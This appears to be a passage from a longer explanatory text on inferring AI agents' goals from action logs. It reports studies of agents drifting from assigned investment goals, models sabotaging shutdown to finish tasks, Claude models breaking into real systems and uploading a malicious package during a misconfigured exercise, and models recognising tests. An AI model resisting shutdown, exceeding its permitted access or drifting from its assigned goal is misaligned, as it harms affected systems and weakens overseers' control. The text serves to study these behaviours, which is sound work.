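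## What the action records of AI agents show about their goals

A language model working as an agent takes a series of actions, such as running commands or trading shares, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. A log of those actions is more like a record of a household's spending over time than a set of answers to separate questions. The economic tests treat five things as known, and the log contains only some of them.

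| What the tests take as known | What an agent's log usually contains |
|---|---|
| The options at each step | The actions taken and often a list of tools, but not everything the agent could have done with them |
| Prices | None, unless the task has a budget |
| Beliefs | What the agent saw, and written reasoning that may not match what led to the action |
| A fixed utility function | The goal in the instructions, which may not be the one the agent acted on |
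| The last period | When the run ended, but not whether the agent expected it to end then |

The log shows the order of the agent's decisions, without which an observer could rule out very little. The missing options are a bigger problem, because an agent that can type any command has too many alternatives to list and may find one that the researcher didn't know about, like the pack of cards at the library.

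Because of these gaps, an observer can mistake new information for a new goal, a false belief for a bad goal, or a reaction to the context for a lasting goal.

### Agents that drift from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and designed the simulation so that the two goals required investing in different shares. They then sent the agent news stories and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal, but never instructed it to switch.

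Their drift score compares each run with a baseline run without this pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available budget into shares that fit its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Without the baseline, an agent that invests badly even without pressure would seem to have changed its goal.

Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a simple instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with an instruction to minimise emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when Arike and colleagues added that the assigned goal was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

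Much of the drift under the simple instruction could therefore come from new information. An agent with a stable goal of serving the fund might read the emails and conclude that the fund's owners now wanted something else. Appeals to helpfulness, such as an email about what pension funds needed, also worked better than blunt demands.

That explanation is less convincing for a second experiment, in which the instructions told the agent in advance to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to its main goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. The models were generally worse at selling the shares they had bought for the temporary goal than at choosing new ones.

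To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, and most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies replaced. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Economists would call this a habit, and their tests assume that habits don't affect choices.

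Newer models resist the pressure but may still copy another agent's drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. They then had the other models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. An observer who saw only the last ten steps of Qwen3-235B's log might conclude that it cared about emissions, although it had pursued profits consistently when it started from scratch.

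Even GPT-5-mini drifted when the instructions didn't explicitly require the agent to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. Menon and colleagues suggest that the model may have been uncertain about the intended goal, or may have interpreted it in a way that suited its existing preferences. The trades alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Why some models resisted shutdown

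In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models were partway through a set of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. An agent would have a reason to resist whether it wanted to keep running or only wanted to finish the problems.

Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed the instructions. They counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance, which is stricter than Palisade's measure of successful sabotage.

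| Instructions and timing | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The last row separates the two goals most directly. Once the problems are finished, only an agent that wants to keep running has a reason to resist, and Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs. This is strong evidence against a survival goal that outweighs instructions in this setting. It doesn't exclude a weak or very rare one, since 1,000 runs without resistance are consistent with a true resistance rate of up to about 0.3%.

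Palisade's researchers agree that the models resisted shutdown largely because of a drive to complete the task, and say they never claimed that the models had a general wish to survive. They and the Google DeepMind team still disagree about how much clearer instructions help. Palisade found that some models still resisted when told to put shutdown first, and the Google DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own.

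The original instructions may also have been clear enough to follow. The researchers had told Gemini to allow a shutdown, and it still failed to comply immediately 16% of the time. An agent that resists shutdown to finish its work can be dangerous whether or not it values its own survival, but a developer would need to know why it resists to predict when it will.

### False beliefs and reckless goals

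An agent can also surprise an observer because its beliefs about the world differ from the observer's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. During training it learns that treatment 1 has an average benefit of 0.6 and treatment 0 has an average benefit of 0.4, so it prescribes treatment 1. It then encounters patients whose blood pressure is controlled by a second drug.

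Two causal models of the disease fit everything that happened in training. Treatment 1 is better for the new patients under one model, by 0.8 to 0.2, while treatment 0 is better under the other, by 0.8 to 0.4. So if the AI switches to treatment 0, its goal may be the same as before. Bellot and colleagues derive the conditions under which past behaviour rules out some future choice, assuming that the agent is competent and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training.

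The same question arose over several real incidents. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It covers four cases in which a Claude model broke into real computer systems during a security exercise. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the real internet.

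In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated beliefs. A model that believed the targets were simulated and had no wish to cause harm could produce the same log as one that suspected they were real and continued anyway.

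In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as simulated. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted new evidence as a sign of a real system in only 1% of its actions.

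Anthropic then restarted the model from a point just before it committed to its plan and changed the evidence it saw. When there were signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. When Anthropic added a plain statement that the target was on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

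A stable but reckless goal could explain this pattern. Suppose the model assigns a value of 1 to going ahead and −1.2 to harming a real system. It would go ahead if it put the chance of a real target at 10% or 80%, because the expected harm would be 0.12 or 0.96, both less than 1, but it would stop if it were certain. Alternatively, its written doubts may have had no effect on its actions, and the plain statement may have worked because it also implied that the target was outside the exercise.

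Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on permission than on whether the target was real. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged that it had found a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise. It engaged with the company's system in 69% of reruns, and in 67% when given further evidence that the company was real. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, mostly limited to reading, and a direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model may have been mistaken about its permission, but it made almost no attempt to check.

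Mythos 5 also showed something like the habit in the investment experiments. It stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A goal inferred from the actions after the reminder would therefore depend on how recent the reminder was.

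### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

Before asking which goal an agent has, a researcher may want to know whether any goal explains its actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts an agent's actions than random choice does. For a single decision with n options, their score is

MEG = max over α of E[log P_α(a)] − log(1/n),

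where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness and P_α(a) is the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent with that goal would take the observed action a. The researcher chooses the α that predicts the behaviour best, and for a longer task adds up the scores of the separate decisions.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always moved away from it would also score 0.69, because the goal of getting cheese, with a negative α, predicts its behaviour perfectly.

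The score also depends on which goals the researcher considers. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse that always goes left scores 0 for wanting cheese but 0.69 for wanting to be on the left. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown goals by searching a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. If the set is large enough, almost any regular behaviour will score highly.

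Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such score can be an objective property of an agent, because it measures how well a chosen formal model fits. They also ask how an observer could tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it by a certain margin. Some matches could in principle distinguish these goals, but a researcher has to think of both goals before knowing which matches to look for.

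Poor results can also come from lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what its skills would allow. In one task, the model measures blocks with a noisy instrument and builds the tallest two-block tower it can. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. If a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17 cm but its towers average 16 cm, its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. Most of the models from 2024 and early 2025 scored below 1, often because they didn't take enough measurements.

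An agent may also pursue something that doesn't help with its task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, navigate grids. It always succeeded when it needed a key to unlock a door in its path. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. An observer could interpret this as a slight preference for keys or as a habit of treating them as useful. Arghal and colleagues point out that experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only under assumptions that language-model agents are unlikely to satisfy, such as optimal behaviour.

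In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to the same model in a similar grid. They estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activations, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each position. In positions held out from fitting, the inferred values predicted 29.2% of its moves before it reasoned and 45.2% afterwards. Guessing among the four possible moves would get 25% right.

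In three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into the wall anyway, so these mistakes didn't come from missing information. A researcher who assumed that the agent's actions followed from its beliefs would have to attribute them to its goals. Okcu and colleagues' model assigns a value directly to the agent's next position, without separating immediate from later reward, so it can't show how the agent discounts the future.

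### Rerunning an agent from a saved state

A researcher can save an AI agent's conversation and the state of its environment, change one thing and let the agent choose again, which isn't possible with a household. To observe off-path behaviour, the researcher can also remove the option the agent chose or start the agent on the branch it didn't take.

Repeating a run without any change can also show whether an agent's behaviour was typical. In another of the incidents that Anthropic assessed, an internal research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. The original outcome was therefore unusual, although the log alone would suggest a firm limit on what the model was willing to do. The model never stopped in reruns that gave the company a fictitious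 name, so the evidence that the company was real did affect its behaviour.

Researchers can use such reruns with a two-step task to test whether an agent foresees its own later choices. Suppose an agent must report last month's sales, using either the north folder or the south folder. Once it opens a folder, it must finish the report from there. It can check the figures itself, ask a person to check them, or copy an unchecked summary if the folder contains one. On the first menu, only the south folder contains a summary, and on the second, only the north folder does. The researcher tells the agent what is in both folders before it chooses. The two menus have the same structure as the two Saturdays, with the summary in place of the chess set.

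A sophisticated agent might open the north folder on the first menu and the south folder on the second, avoiding the summary both times to stop itself from copying it. A naive agent can't make both of these choices.

Because the agent's choices vary between runs, the researcher has to compare percentages. If the agent opens the north folder in 80% of runs on the first menu and the south folder in 75% of runs on the second, these add up to 155%. A naive agent's total can't exceed 100%, even if its preferences vary randomly from run to run, as long as they vary in the same way on both menus.

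| Shares to add together | Naive model | Sophisticated model |
|---|---|---|
| Opens north on the first menu; opens south on the second | Rejected if above 100% | Can exceed 100% |
| Opens south on the first menu without copying; opens north on the second without copying | Can exceed 100% | Rejected if above 100% |

In the second row, the agent chooses the folder with a summary but then doesn't copy the summary, like the person who went wherever there was a chess set but didn't play.

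With 1,000 runs on each menu, sampling error is about two percentage points, so a total of 155% would be decisive but 103% would not. An agent that chose folders by coin toss would average 100% in the first row and less in the second, so the test has almost no power to detect purely random choice.

The branch that the agent didn't take can provide a further check. Suppose the total in the first row is 155%, which the sophisticated model could explain as the agent avoiding the summaries. The researcher reruns the first menu with only the south folder available and the second with only the north folder. If the agent was avoiding the summaries, the rates at which it copies them in the two reruns must add up to at least 55%, the amount by which the original total exceeded 100%. If it copies them in only 5% of runs each time, avoiding temptation can't explain its earlier choices, and the researcher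 can reject the sophisticated model too.

Both tests of the sophisticated model assume that the agent knows what it will do later in the same run. Suppose instead that it knows only that it has a one-in-ten chance of copying a summary, but values copying so highly that this chance decides which folder it opens. It would open the folder with a summary every time and leave the summary alone in 90% of runs. The researcher can measure how often the agent copies, but must also assume a limit on how strongly the agent values copying. The same problem arose with the snacks, where a strong preference on one day in a hundred could justify an advance choice.

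### What could invalidate the test

The wording of the menus could lead a researcher to reject the naive model wrongly, because an agent that merely preferred the folder with the shorter description would avoid the summary both times. To guard against this, the researcher can add an irrelevant file, such as a lunch menu, to the folder without a summary, and repeat the test with different wordings and folder orders.

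The agent might also infer from the summary that someone had already done the work, or that the researcher was testing whether it would cheat. Its beliefs would then differ between the two menus, and the researcher could mistake that difference for a conflict between the agent's earlier and later preferences.

Models can notice signs that they are being tested. In the original version of the shutdown experiment, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs where it didn't comply immediately. When Gemini was told in advance to allow shutdown, there were fewer such runs, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of them. Arghal and colleagues mention the more worrying possibility that a system with harmful goals could behave well in a test because doing so served those goals.

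Each rerun from a saved log includes the agent's earlier actions, so an agent that has already behaved recklessly may continue the pattern. Anthropic also had to use another Claude model to simulate the responses to some actions, so those reruns didn't exactly reproduce the original environment.

Starting again in a new simulation avoids using the old record but makes the model's beliefs harder to interpret. When Anthropic recreated the security exercise this way, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning, which was correct this time because the situation was simulated.
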